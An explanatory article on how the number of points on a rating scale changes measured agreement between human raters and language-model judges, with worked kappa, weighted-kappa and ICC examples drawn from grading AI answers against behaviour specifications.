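# How the number of points on a rating scale affects agreement between human raters and between AI judges

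## Rating formats and the measures of agreement between raters

A rating scale is a fixed set of grades that a rater, whether a person or a language model, can give to an item such as an essay, an X-ray or a chatbot's answer. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about how many grades a scale should have. The question is being asked again because AI developers now have people and models grade AI answers in bulk, often against a written rule of behaviour. When two raters give the same answer different grades, a longer scale might capture a real difference that a shorter one would miss, or it might only give the raters more ways to differ. Telling these apart requires a measure of agreement, but there are several, and the same set of grades can show very low agreement on one and perfect agreement on another.

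Rules like "do not add moral advice that was not asked for" appear in behaviour specifications, the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists moralizing to a person who "hasn't asked for ethical guidance" among the faults it wants Claude to avoid. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of that company's specification, gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, while the violating answer starts with ethical questions for the founder to consider first.

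Suppose a model writes a complete, usable plan but breaks the rule slightly by ending with one sentence urging the founder to think about the health of future customers. A pass/fail grader must either fail a good answer over one sentence or pass an answer that broke the rule. On a scale from 1 (flagrant violation) to 5 (full compliance), the same grader might give it a 4. On a scale from 0 to 100, the grader might give it an 82 but would struggle to explain why it wasn't a 78. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees a second answer and says which is better, without judging whether either complies. The plan with the stray sentence beats a plan that opens with a page of ethical questions and loses to a plan with no moral remark.

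### Granularity and numeric range

Moving from a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale increases both the numeric range and the granularity, which is the number of distinct grades a rater may give (from 5 to 101, if raters stick to whole numbers). Either can change without the other. For example, a 0–100 scale that allows only multiples of 25 has the same granularity as a 1–5 scale, and a 0–1 scale with two decimals has the same granularity as a 0–100 scale with whole numbers.

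Studies that compare rating scales do not always vary the number of points. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models grade the same items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales, and allowed fractions on all three. Nominally, this changed the range but not the granularity, although raters could choose to use only whole numbers. The result is therefore not clean evidence about the effect of the number of points.

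Results can also be reported on a scale with fewer points than the one used for grading. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its specification. A language-model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts, scores each answer's compliance from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median becomes the final score. A 6 or 7 counts as compliant, which reduces the seven grades to two. The tobacco plan with its stray sentence would pass with a median of 6 but not 5.

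### Agreement, reliability, repeatability and accuracy

Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) write in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* that researchers regularly confuse agreement with reliability. Agreement is the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability is how well the scores tell items apart, measured as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items.

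Reliability therefore depends on the items as well as the raters. If a grader's errors have a variance of 1 and true compliance in a mixed batch of answers has a variance of 4, real differences make up 4/5 of the total variance and the reliability is 0.8. If the same grader scores a batch of similar answers, with a true variance of 1, the reliability drops to 0.5, even though the typical error is the same size. So a fair comparison of two scales by their reliability has to use the same items for both.

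Raters also disagree with their own earlier scores. Repeatability is how closely one rater's scores match when they rate the same item again. *Intrarater and interrater agreement and reliability of vestibular evoked myogenic potential*, a clinical paper about a test of the balance system, uses the term only for repeats by the same rater with the same procedure and instrument, in the same place and within a short time. When the rater changes, the paper uses the term reproducibility instead.

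Agreement between raters does not guarantee accuracy. If two graders both wrongly believe that a rule bans any mention of health, they will both fail a tobacco plan that neutrally lists the legal requirements for warning labels. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that validity is hard to assess without a reference standard. Compliance with a behaviour rule has no reference standard apart from more human judgement, so developers usually build one from that. For *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two people independently labelled 60 items and then settled their disagreements to produce one consensus label per item. Each candidate judge graded the items three times. GPT-5.1 matched the consensus well (a kappa of 0.815, on the measure defined below) and gave only one inconsistent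 label across the repeats. The second finding shows repeatability but not accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake on every run.

Raters can also agree on a score but disagree about the reasons for it. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people and a language-model judge scored AI behaviour from 1 to 5, and the judge came within one point of the people's average in 84% of scenarios. Both also ticked the desired behaviours they had seen, but the judge ticked only 63% of those that a majority of the people had ticked.

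Survey research, the source of much of the evidence on scale length, mostly measures how consistent one person's answers are. A respondent answers the same question again two weeks later, or answers ten questions about one attitude, and the researcher checks whether the answers are consistent. The usual statistic for the ten questions is Cronbach's alpha. No second rater grades the respondent's attitude, so these studies don't measure agreement between raters. Seven-point questionnaires may well have a higher Cronbach's alpha than three-point ones, but that doesn't show whether two graders would agree better about the tobacco plan on seven points. Researchers studying AI judges can overlook this difference fairly easily. Li and colleagues, for example, cite several survey experiments as grounds for expecting the scale to affect a judge's reliability.

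### Exact agreement and the kappa family

Exact agreement is the simplest measure:

exact agreement = (items to which both raters give the same grade) / (all items)

Under percent agreement, any difference between two scores counts as a full disagreement, so 4 against 5 counts the same as 1 against 5. Percent agreement also includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading them, will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

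Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the exact agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each grade. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and negative values are worse than chance. *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, a handbook chapter, gives an example in which two raters mark ten subjects as having or lacking a trait. They agree on seven, so p is 0.70. One rater says yes seven times and the other six times, so e is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or 0.35, which means that 70% agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

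Plain kappa is the usual measure of agreement for pass/fail labels of AI behaviour. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language-model judge labelled whether responses showed a given violation. The people and the judge agreed on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a human panel and a committee of three judges labelled whether answers behaved properly when their sources conflicted. They agreed on 74.5% of labels, with a kappa of 0.41. The chance agreement calculated from these figures is roughly 54% in the first study and 57% in the second, so the gap in kappa mostly reflects a real gap in agreement. When violations are rare, however, kappa can be low despite high agreement.

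Researchers often describe agreement with verbal labels, such as "substantial" for a kappa of 0.71, but these labels follow a convention that doesn't take the task into account. It is more informative to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, as *EUDAIMONIA* does. Pairs of people who labelled the same items reached a kappa of 0.76, so the judge, at 0.71, was nearly as close to the people as they were to each other. *From Evidence to Judgment* interprets its agreement of 0.41 cautiously and reports the behaviour result only as a direction of improvement.

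With more than two grades, plain kappa throws away the order of the scale. Weighted kappa puts it back by charging more for larger disagreements:

weighted κ = 1 − (Σ w × o) / (Σ w × c)

The sums run over every combination of a grade i from one rater and a grade j from the other. For each combination, o is the observed share of items, c is the share expected by chance, and w is the penalty. Linear weights set w to the distance |i − j|, and quadratic weights set it to the square, (i − j)². If one grader gives the tobacco plan 4 and the other gives it 5, the penalty is 1 with either set of weights. If they give it 1 and 5, the penalty is 4 with linear weights and 16 with quadratic ones. Setting the penalty to 1 for every disagreement gives plain kappa. The choice of weights makes no difference on a pass/fail scale because all disagreements are the same size.

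The handbook chapter gives an example in which two raters use a three-grade scale, agree on six of eight items, and differ by one grade on the other two. Unweighted kappa is 0.62, and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.78. Choosing between these figures requires a judgment about how bad a near miss is, which statistics cannot settle. A published weighted kappa is hard to use unless the authors name the weights.

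Krippendorff's alpha has the same shape and copes with any number of raters and with missing grades:

α = 1 − D / E

In alpha, D is the average disagreement between two grades of the same item, and E is the average disagreement between any two grades in the whole pool, regardless of rater or item. The analyst chooses how to weight disagreements. The nominal version counts every difference as 1, and the interval version uses the squared distance between the grades. Because the pool combines all raters' grades, one rater's habit of grading low reduces alpha. The same habit reduces kappa less, because kappa's chance term takes each rater's own grading habits into account. Alpha is also an average over raters who may differ a lot. The three judges in *From Evidence to Judgment* had a nominal alpha of 0.46, while kappa for the separate pairs of judges ranged from 0.37 to 0.61.

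### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, treats grades as numbers and is the most direct measure of reliability. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, build it from a simple model of a score:

score = overall average + the item's true difference from average + the rater's strictness + noise

Strictness is a rater's steady tendency to grade lower or higher than others. Write I for the variance of the true differences between items, S for the variance of strictness between raters, and N for the variance of the noise. There are then two ICCs for a single rater:

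absolute agreement: ICC(A,1) = I / (I + S + N)

consistency: ICC(C,1) = I / (I + N)

The absolute-agreement version counts a constant offset between raters as error, and the consistency version ignores it. Many papers use an older notation, in which the absolute version is ICC(2,1) and the consistency version is ICC(3,1). Nobody observes the variances directly, so software estimates them from an analysis of variance. With n items and k raters:

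ICC(A,1) = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSR − MSE))

MSI, MSR and MSE are the mean squares for items, raters and the residual. Dropping the last term of the denominator gives ICC(C,1).

If each rater grades each item only once, the noise term N includes both random variation (the grader was tired, or the model sampled a different word) and raters' lasting reactions to particular items, such as one grader's unusual dislike of health warnings. The two can be separated only if the same rater grades the same item more than once.

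Measures of agreement can give very different results for the same ratings. For example, two graders score five answers from 1 to 5. The first gives 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The second sees the same differences between the answers but is one grade stricter, and gives 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

| Measure | What counts as disagreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | any difference | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | any difference, beyond chance | −0.25 |
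| Weighted kappa, linear | distance between grades | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | squared distance | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | squared distance, pooled raters | 0.65 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | strictness and noise | 0.72 |
| ICC, consistency | noise only | 1.00 |

The quadratically weighted kappa and the absolute-agreement ICC have similar values because they are algebraically related, as Warrens (2014) shows in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*. With many items, they match. If the same five pairs of grades recurred over thousands of answers, both would be 0.68. Warrens also remarks that the absolute and consistency ICCs coincide in large samples, but that holds only when no rater is consistently stricter than another. In this case the consistency ICC stays at 1.00 however many answers the graders get through,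 because grading more answers doesn't remove a difference in strictness.

The choice of ICC depends on how the grades will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with ratings of attractiveness. Consistency is enough if a researcher wants the top and bottom faces from a ranking, because a rater who marks everyone down does little harm. If the researcher wants every face above a set score, the raters need absolute agreement. The paper adds that Cronbach's alpha is a consistency ICC for an average of several ratings, so it is also unaffected by constant offsets between raters. Similarly, a developer who only wants to know which of two models moralizes less can use a strict judge, provided that the same judge grades both. But OpenAI's test has a cut between 5 and 6, so a judge one grade stricter would turn every 6 into a failure. Liljequist and colleagues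 recommend reporting both ICCs whenever raters differ in strictness, since the gap between them shows how much of the disagreement comes from strictness.

Pearson's correlation, which many studies of language-model judges report, is an even looser measure of agreement. It is unaffected by a constant offset between two raters or by one rater spreading grades more widely than the other. A grader who uses only 3, 4 and 5 can correlate perfectly with one who uses 1, 3 and 5.

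### One rater and a panel

All the ICCs so far describe a single rater. Many studies average several raters and report the reliability of the average, which is higher, often by a lot. Averaging k raters leaves the real differences between items alone and divides the unwanted variance by k, as long as the raters' errors are independent. If r is the reliability of one rater, some algebra gives the reliability R of the average, known as the Spearman-Brown formula:

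R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4 and five raters, R is 2 / 2.6, or 0.77, so five mediocre raters are fairly reliable as a panel. Each additional rater improves R by less, and ten such raters reach only 0.87.

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions* reports the ICC for one rater and for the mean of three, based on three people who graded AI answers to questions about recovery from back surgery. For the quality of the answers, the ICC was 0.524 for one rater and 0.768 for the mean, which is what the formula predicts. For relevance, individual raters barely agreed (0.154), and averaging all three raised the ICC only to 0.353.

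The reliability of a single rater and the reliability of a whole panel are easy to confuse because both are called ICC. A panel of twelve can reach an ICC of 0.96 when each member's reliability is only 0.65. For anyone who plans to use one grader per answer, the single-rater figure is the relevant one, and it can be calculated from the panel's ICC and the number of raters.

When a panel consists of one language model asked several times, its scores are not fully independent. Taking the median of five scores, as in OpenAI's test, reduces random variation from sampling, but all five come from a judge with the same strictness and the same reading of the rule. If that judge tends to rate a closing remark about customers' health as harmless, most of the five scores will reflect that. An r estimated from such repeats and put into the Spearman-Brown formula therefore predicts how repeatable the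 judge's average will be, but not how well that average will agree with other raters.

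## Why agreement figures change when the number of categories changes

The number of grades affects a measure of agreement even when the raters' judgements stay the same. If a developer collects grades on a four-point scale and later merges them into pass and fail, exact agreement cannot fall, but quadratically weighted kappa often falls. Anyone comparing a longer scale with a shorter one therefore has to work out how much of the difference in agreement comes from the raters and how much comes from how the measure is calculated.

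### Merging four grades into two

Suppose two raters, A and B, grade 100 answers for compliance with a rule, from 1 (flagrant violation) to 4 (full compliance). Each cell shows how many answers received that pair of grades.

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A gives 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| A gives 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| A gives 4 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 17 |

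The raters agree on the 52 answers along the diagonal. Each rater uses every grade 25 times, so the raters would agree on 25 answers by chance alone. Kappa is (0.52 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.36.

Of the other 48 answers, 42 have grades one apart, 6 have grades two apart, and none have grades three apart. If the raters had assigned the same grades at random, these counts would average 37.5, 25 and 12.5. With linear weights, the observed penalty is 42 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 54 and the chance penalty is 125, so kappa is 1 − 54/125, or 0.57. With quadratic weights, the penalties are 42 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 66 and 250, so kappa is 0.74.

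If grades 1 and 2 are counted as a fail and grades 3 and 4 as a pass, the raters both fail 41 answers, both pass 41 and split on 18, so exact agreement rises to 82%. Chance agreement also rises, from 25% to 50%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. All three kappas are 0.64 because a two-grade scale has only one size of disagreement.

| Measure | Observed and chance penalty, four grades | Value | Observed and chance penalty, two grades | Value |
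|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | – | 52% | – | 82% |
| Kappa | 48 and 75 | 0.36 | 18 and 50 | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 54 and 125 | 0.57 | 18 and 50 | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 66 and 250 | 0.74 | 18 and 50 | 0.64 |

Exact agreement rises on a pass/fail scale because 30 of the disagreements between neighbouring grades were between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and a pass/fail scale doesn't record those. Moving from two grades to four turns those 30 agreements into disagreements, although neither rater has become less sure of their judgments.

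Plain kappa rises for the same reason. Merging categories removes 30 of the 48 observed disagreements but only a third of the disagreements expected by chance. With linear weights, the observed and expected penalties shrink by similar proportions (67% and 60%), so weighted kappa changes much less.

Quadratically weighted kappa falls when a four-grade scale is reduced to pass/fail because the chance penalty no longer includes large gaps between raters. Random graders on the four-grade scale would often be two or three grades apart, and these gaps account for 212.5 of the 250 penalty points expected by chance. Real raters seldom differ by that much, which raises their kappa considerably on the four-grade scale but not on pass/fail.

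Two developers could draw opposite conclusions from the same 100 pairs of judgements. One who reports plain kappa would conclude that pass/fail is much more reliable than four grades (0.64 against 0.36). One who reports quadratically weighted kappa would conclude that four grades are more reliable than pass/fail (0.74 against 0.64).

### It matters which grades are merged

Moving the pass mark from the middle of the scale lowers kappa from 0.64 to 0.47 if it goes between 1 and 2, and to 0.57 if it goes between 3 and 4. With the strictest pass mark, the raters agree on 84% of answers, slightly more than with the middle one, but kappa is lower because both raters fail most answers, which raises chance agreement to 62.5%.

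These three numbers also explain why linear weights gave 0.57. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) notes that linearly weighted kappa is an average of the kappas for every possible two-way cut, in which each cut counts in proportion to its chance disagreement. Here the calculation is (0.375 × 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.375 × 0.57) / 1.25. Adding grades to a scale adds cuts to this average, and there is no general reason for that to raise or lower it much.

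Merging categories can also lower plain kappa. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, reprints a table of 232 cases in three categories: no atopy (a tendency to allergic disease), atopy without neurodermatitis (a form of eczema), and neurodermatitis. Kappa for the three categories is 0.73. Merging the two atopy categories raises it to 0.79, but merging the first two categories, which leaves neurodermatitis against everything else, lowers it to 0.50. Each rating had only 11 or 12 neurodermatitis cases, and the two ratings had only 6 of these in common.

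Merging categories improves agreement when raters' disagreements fall inside the merged categories rather than across the boundaries between them, though researchers sometimes expect it to help regardless. *The clubfoot assessment protocol (CAP)*, a paper on a detailed scheme for assessing children's feet and movement, reports an unweighted kappa of 0.13 and a weighted kappa of 0.46 for grades of running in one age group. The paper takes this as a sign that combining categories would increase reliability. A gap that large does suggest that many of the disagreements were between nearby grades, but it doesn't show whether merging would put those grades in the same category.

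The way grades are merged can change which of several models appears to agree best with people. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they endorsed reporting each of 166 items in spinal surgery research. To compare the answers with three levels of consensus among surgeons (none, moderate and strong), they merged the models' five grades into three. They tried three ways of merging the grades, always with linear weights.

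| Merged grades | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1–3, 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Claude comes first in the top row and Gemini in the other two. The ranking probably changes because the models gave a 4 or 5 to between 81% and 96% of the items, so merging 4 with 5 removed most of the variation in their answers. After the merge, exact agreement with the surgeons was 51% or 52% for all three models. İyigün and colleagues conclude that weighted kappa cannot rank the models in this setting, which seems right.

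Their test of repeatability produced another reversal, this time without any merging. The researchers had each model grade 40 of the items three times. Gemini gave the same grade all three times for 55% of the items and Claude for 67.5%, but Krippendorff's alpha was higher for Gemini (0.93 against 0.87). Claude changed its grade less often, but its three grades were more than one point apart for 15% of the items, compared with 10% for Gemini.

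### The same impressions on 2, 7 and 100 grades

The counts in the worked table were invented, but a more general calculation can be made by modeling the raters' impressions. Suppose each rater forms a continuous impression of how compliant an answer is, the impressions are normally distributed, and the two raters' impressions correlate at r. Each rater fails the half of the answers below the median and passes the rest.

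The probability that both impressions lie above the median is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, with the arcsine in radians. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the probability that both lie below it is the same. Adding the two gives the exact agreement:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Chance agreement is 1/2, because each rater passes half the answers. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives:

κ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

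When the raters' impressions correlate at r = 0.8, they agree on 80% of the pass/fail labels and kappa is 0.59. A pass/fail kappa of 0.59 can therefore understate how closely their impressions match. Kappa here equals the correlation between the two sets of labels. *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence* (Vargha, Rudas and colleagues, 1996) derives the formula for this correlation, correcting a 1940 textbook rule that multiplied r by 0.637. That rule gives 0.637 even when r is 1, although two raters with identical impressions must give identical labels. The correct formula converts correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 between impressions into kappas of 0.33, 0.49 and 0.71.

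The formula holds only for a split at the median. In the worked table, kappa was lower at both off-centre pass marks than at the middle one, so a rule that nearly every answer satisfies would probably give a kappa below 0.59 with the same raters.

The approach extends to longer scales, which means keeping the distribution of impressions fixed and changing only the grid of categories laid over it. Agresti (1976) used this design in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association* to see which measures of association stay stable from one grid to another. Applied to kappa, with r still at 0.8 and evenly spaced grades that cover three standard deviations on either side of the average, it gives these approximate values:

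| Grades | Exact agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa, linear | Weighted kappa, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 47% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The raters are the same in every row. With 100 grades, their scores differ by about eight points on average, so they rarely match exactly, and plain kappa is close to what guessing would give. Quadratically weighted kappa rises to the correlation between the raters' impressions.

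Linearly weighted kappa barely changes with the number of categories because it compares the average distance between the raters' grades with the average distance expected by chance. Doubling the number of grades doubles both distances, so their ratio stays nearly the same. The same would be true of squared distances if coarse grades didn't round off the raters' impressions. Rounding adds about the same amount to the observed and chance squared distances, but the observed one is smaller, so it grows by a much larger proportion. Quadratically weighted kappa is therefore lowest on the coarsest scale.

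In *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) showed that quadratically weighted kappa should rise with the number of categories under many conditions, and that linearly weighted kappa appears to be less sensitive to the number of categories. They warned readers to consider both the number of categories and the weights before interpreting any weighted kappa. For example, equally good raters could produce a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.75 in a seven-point study and 0.59 in a pass/fail study.

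### Choosing the weights

Quadratic weights usually give higher values than linear ones. In *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, van Oest (2023) cites a comparison by Warrens in which this was true for 19 of 20 published tables. Van Oest also explains that steeper weights raise the coefficient when the ratio of observed pairs to pairs expected by chance tends to fall as the distance between grades grows. In the worked table, this ratio is 42/37.5 = 1.12 for pairs one grade apart, 6/25 = 0.24 for two and 0 for three, which is why the value rose from 0.36 to 0.57 to 0.74 as the weights became steeper. Nearly all competent raters produce a pattern like this, so a researcher who wants a high number can get one by choosing quadratic weights, which van Oest mentions as a known abuse.

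The coefficient with quadratic weights can also stay the same when raters agree on more items. Warrens constructs three tables on a three-grade scale that differ only in how many items both raters put in the middle grade (0, 21 and 71). Exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84%, and the linear coefficient rises from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, but the quadratic coefficient is 0.50 in all three tables. The same thing happens on any scale with an odd number of grades if one rater uses the grades symmetrically around the middle. Warrens treats this as a failure of the coefficient and recommends linear weights.

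That verdict is fair for measuring agreement but less convincing for measuring reliability. An item that both raters put in the middle of the scale adds no error, but it doesn't help show that they can tell items apart.

Vanbelle (2016), in *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients*, recommends reporting both the linear and the quadratic weighted kappa. The linear coefficient compares the average distance between the raters' grades with the average expected by chance, while the quadratic one is more sensitive to occasional large disagreements. Two tables can have the same linear value of 0.47 but quadratic values of 0.45 and 0.62, because one has many more disagreements between opposite ends of the scale. If only one coefficient can be reported, Vanbelle prefers the linear one, partly because it depends less on the number of categories. *Test–retest reliability of an infectious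 disease questionnaire*, a paper from the pretests for a large German health study, gives the same reason for using linear weights.

Many researchers still choose quadratic weights. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses them to compare graders on the grounds that neighbouring grades are more alike than distant ones and that larger discrepancies deserve progressively larger penalties. But linear weights also treat neighbouring grades as more alike. Van Oest uses the regrading of exams as an example for weights less steep than linear, since one-step differences are normal there but larger ones quickly become unacceptable. On a five-grade scale, a one-grade difference receives a sixteenth of the maximum penalty with quadratic weights, a quarter with linear weights, and half if the penalty is the square root of the distance.

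When compliance grades have a pass mark, a judge could have an excellent quadratic kappa with people and still regularly disagree with them about which answers pass. In OpenAI's seven-point test, the difference between a 5 and a 6 changes whether an answer passes, but quadratic weights give it only 1/36 of the maximum penalty. Kappa calculated on the pass/fail verdicts would be more useful to report.

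The usual verbal labels make this worse, because researchers apply the same cut-offs to every version of kappa. Warrens argues against this because the versions measure the same thing to different extents. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists as one of kappa's drawbacks that its values cannot be compared reliably across studies.

### The simulation behind "seven points"

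One of the more influential arguments for the familiar advice that a rating scale should have about seven points comes from a computer simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*. They wanted a rule for clinical researchers who had no other basis for choosing the number of points.

In the simulation, a program generated pairs of grades for 200 imaginary cases on scales with 2 to 100 points. The researchers fixed the average exact agreement at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70%. They also fixed how often one rater gave the higher grade when the two disagreed, from a 50/50 split to 90/10. They ran each combination of settings 10,000 times and measured reliability with an intraclass correlation equivalent to quadratically weighted kappa.

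Reliability was always lowest with 2 points and highest with 100. It rose most between 2 and 3 points, kept rising up to 7, and rose little after that. At 60% exact agreement with an even split, reliability was 0.54 on 7 points and 0.59 on 100. Cicchetti and colleagues called the difference statistically and clinically trivial, and both values count as "fair" by the rough guidelines they used. They concluded that researchers lose the most reliability with a two-point scale, lose less with 3 to 6 points, and can treat 7 points as interchangeable with 100. They limited this conclusion to cases where the researcher has no better information and the grades divide up an underlying continuous scale.

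The simulation's weak point is its assumption that exact agreement stays the same as the scale gets longer. Two raters who give the same answer 60% of the time are barely better than chance on a pass/fail scale, but extremely good on a 100-point scale. At the 50% setting, two raters on a two-point scale with an even split do no better than chance. The simulation therefore compared poor raters on short scales with excellent raters on long scales, which is why the long scales came out ahead.

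A short formula reproduces the results almost exactly. The researchers specified how often the raters matched and which of them graded higher, but not how far apart the other grades were. Suppose the raters use all k grades equally often and their disagreements fall evenly over every pair of different grades. The choice of weights then makes no difference, and with exact agreement p every version of kappa becomes:

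κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

| Grades (k) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ at p = 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The simulation's values for 7 and 100 points were 0.54 and 0.59. Only 1/k, the agreement expected by chance, changes along the row. It drops quickly at first (from 50% to 33% to 25%) and then slowly approaches zero, so kappa levels off just below 0.60. The formula has no term for how finely people can judge. The curve also flattens smoothly, with no break at seven, so someone with a different idea of a trivial gain could have stopped at five or ten.

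Evenly spread disagreements are also unrealistic. On a 100-point scale, such raters would give exactly the same score to 60% of the answers and differ by an average of 34 points on the rest. Raters with the normally distributed impressions described earlier would match exactly only 4% of the time on that scale, with a typical gap of about eight points. Real raters are much closer to this second pattern. Both people and language-model judges match exactly less often when there are more grades to choose from.

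Quadratically weighted kappa still levels off under a more realistic assumption. When the graders' impressions correlate at 0.8, it is 0.71 on five evenly spaced grades, 0.75 on seven and 0.80 on a hundred. So a researcher who reports it can expect little improvement from going far beyond seven points, provided that the longer scale doesn't change the graders' impressions. The simulation can't be used to test that condition, and it gives no reason to think that people can tell seven levels of compliance apart. It also doesn't show that two graders will agree more often if a developer replaces pass/fail with seven points, because how often they would agree was an assumption of the simulation.

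## Rounding error, rater noise and the number of points people can use

It is easier to predict how a longer scale would affect two graders by starting from their impressions than by assuming how often they agree. Suppose a grader's impression of an answer's compliance is a number between 0 and 100. The final grade can miss the answer's true level because the impression is wrong (rater noise) or because no grade on the scale matches the impression (rounding error). Adding grades reduces the rounding error but doesn't change the rater noise.

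### How much reliability rounding costs

A scale with k evenly spaced grades divides impressions into bands 100/k wide. With five grades the bands are 20 wide, so an impression of 67 falls in the band from 60 to 80 and counts as 70. If impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere in a band of width s, their average squared distance from the middle is s²/12, which is about 33 for five grades.

Adding this to the consistency ICC for a single rater gives:

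reliability = I / (I + N + s²/12)

As before, I is the variance of the true differences between items and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose the true levels of the answers have a standard deviation of 20, so I is 400. The table compares graders whose noise has a standard deviation of 12 (N = 144) with more precise graders whose noise has a standard deviation of 4 (N = 16).

| Grades | Rounding variance | Reliability, noise SD 12 | Reliability, noise SD 4 |
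|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 17 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| No rounding | 0 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Precise graders gain most from a finer scale. On a five-point scale, their rounding variance is twice their noise variance, so rounding causes most of the error in their grades. For the noisier graders, rounding is less than a fifth of the total error on the same scale, and removing all of it would raise their reliability by only 0.04.

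Doubling the number of grades cuts the rounding variance to a quarter, so the first few extra grades remove most of it. Once the bands are as narrow as the standard deviation of the noise, rounding adds only a twelfth to the noise variance. That happens at about eight grades for the noisier graders and 25 for the precise ones, so the number of grades needed depends on the grader.

The formula is an approximation that treats rounding as extra noise, unrelated between graders. This fails on very coarse scales, because two precise graders with nearly the same impression usually round it the same way. For pass/fail grades and noise with a standard deviation of 4, the approximation predicts a reliability of 0.64, but the exact arcsine formula for a split at the median gives a correlation of 0.82 between the two graders. The extra agreement comes only from shared rounding errors, so the grades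 are no closer to the true level of each answer.

It also fails when scores pile up at one end. If impressions average 90 with a standard deviation of 5, about 98% of answers get the top grade on an evenly spaced five-point scale. Adding grades below 80 would barely help, but splitting the band from 80 to 100 would help a lot. In a similar case, clinicians usually merged the top three answers (regularly, often, and very often or constantly) on a Dutch questionnaire about psychological distress. Van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, found that this made the scores less precise for people with medium or high distress, whose answers the merger affected most.

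### If more options add noise

The table assumes that graders' impressions are equally noisy on every scale, which many psychologists doubt. Someone who can easily choose between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale may struggle with the same choice on a 20-point scale, and may hesitate, guess or lose patience on a 100-point one.

In the example, moving from five grades to ten removes 25 points of rounding variance. For the noisier graders, whose noise has a standard deviation of 12, the move helps only if that figure stays below 13. Moving from ten grades to 101 helps them only if it stays below 12.3. The precise graders' noise can increase more, since going from five grades to ten would still help them if it rose from 4 to 6. But for both groups, the gains beyond ten grades are so small that a little confusion would cancel them.

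Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated ratings in which noise either stayed constant or grew as options were added. (A Likert scale has a few ordered answers, such as "disagree" and "agree", and a visual analogue scale is a line on which the respondent marks a point.) With constant noise, simulated scores tracked the true values better as options increased, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10 options. When noise grew with the number of options, the scores improved only up to a certain number and then got worse.

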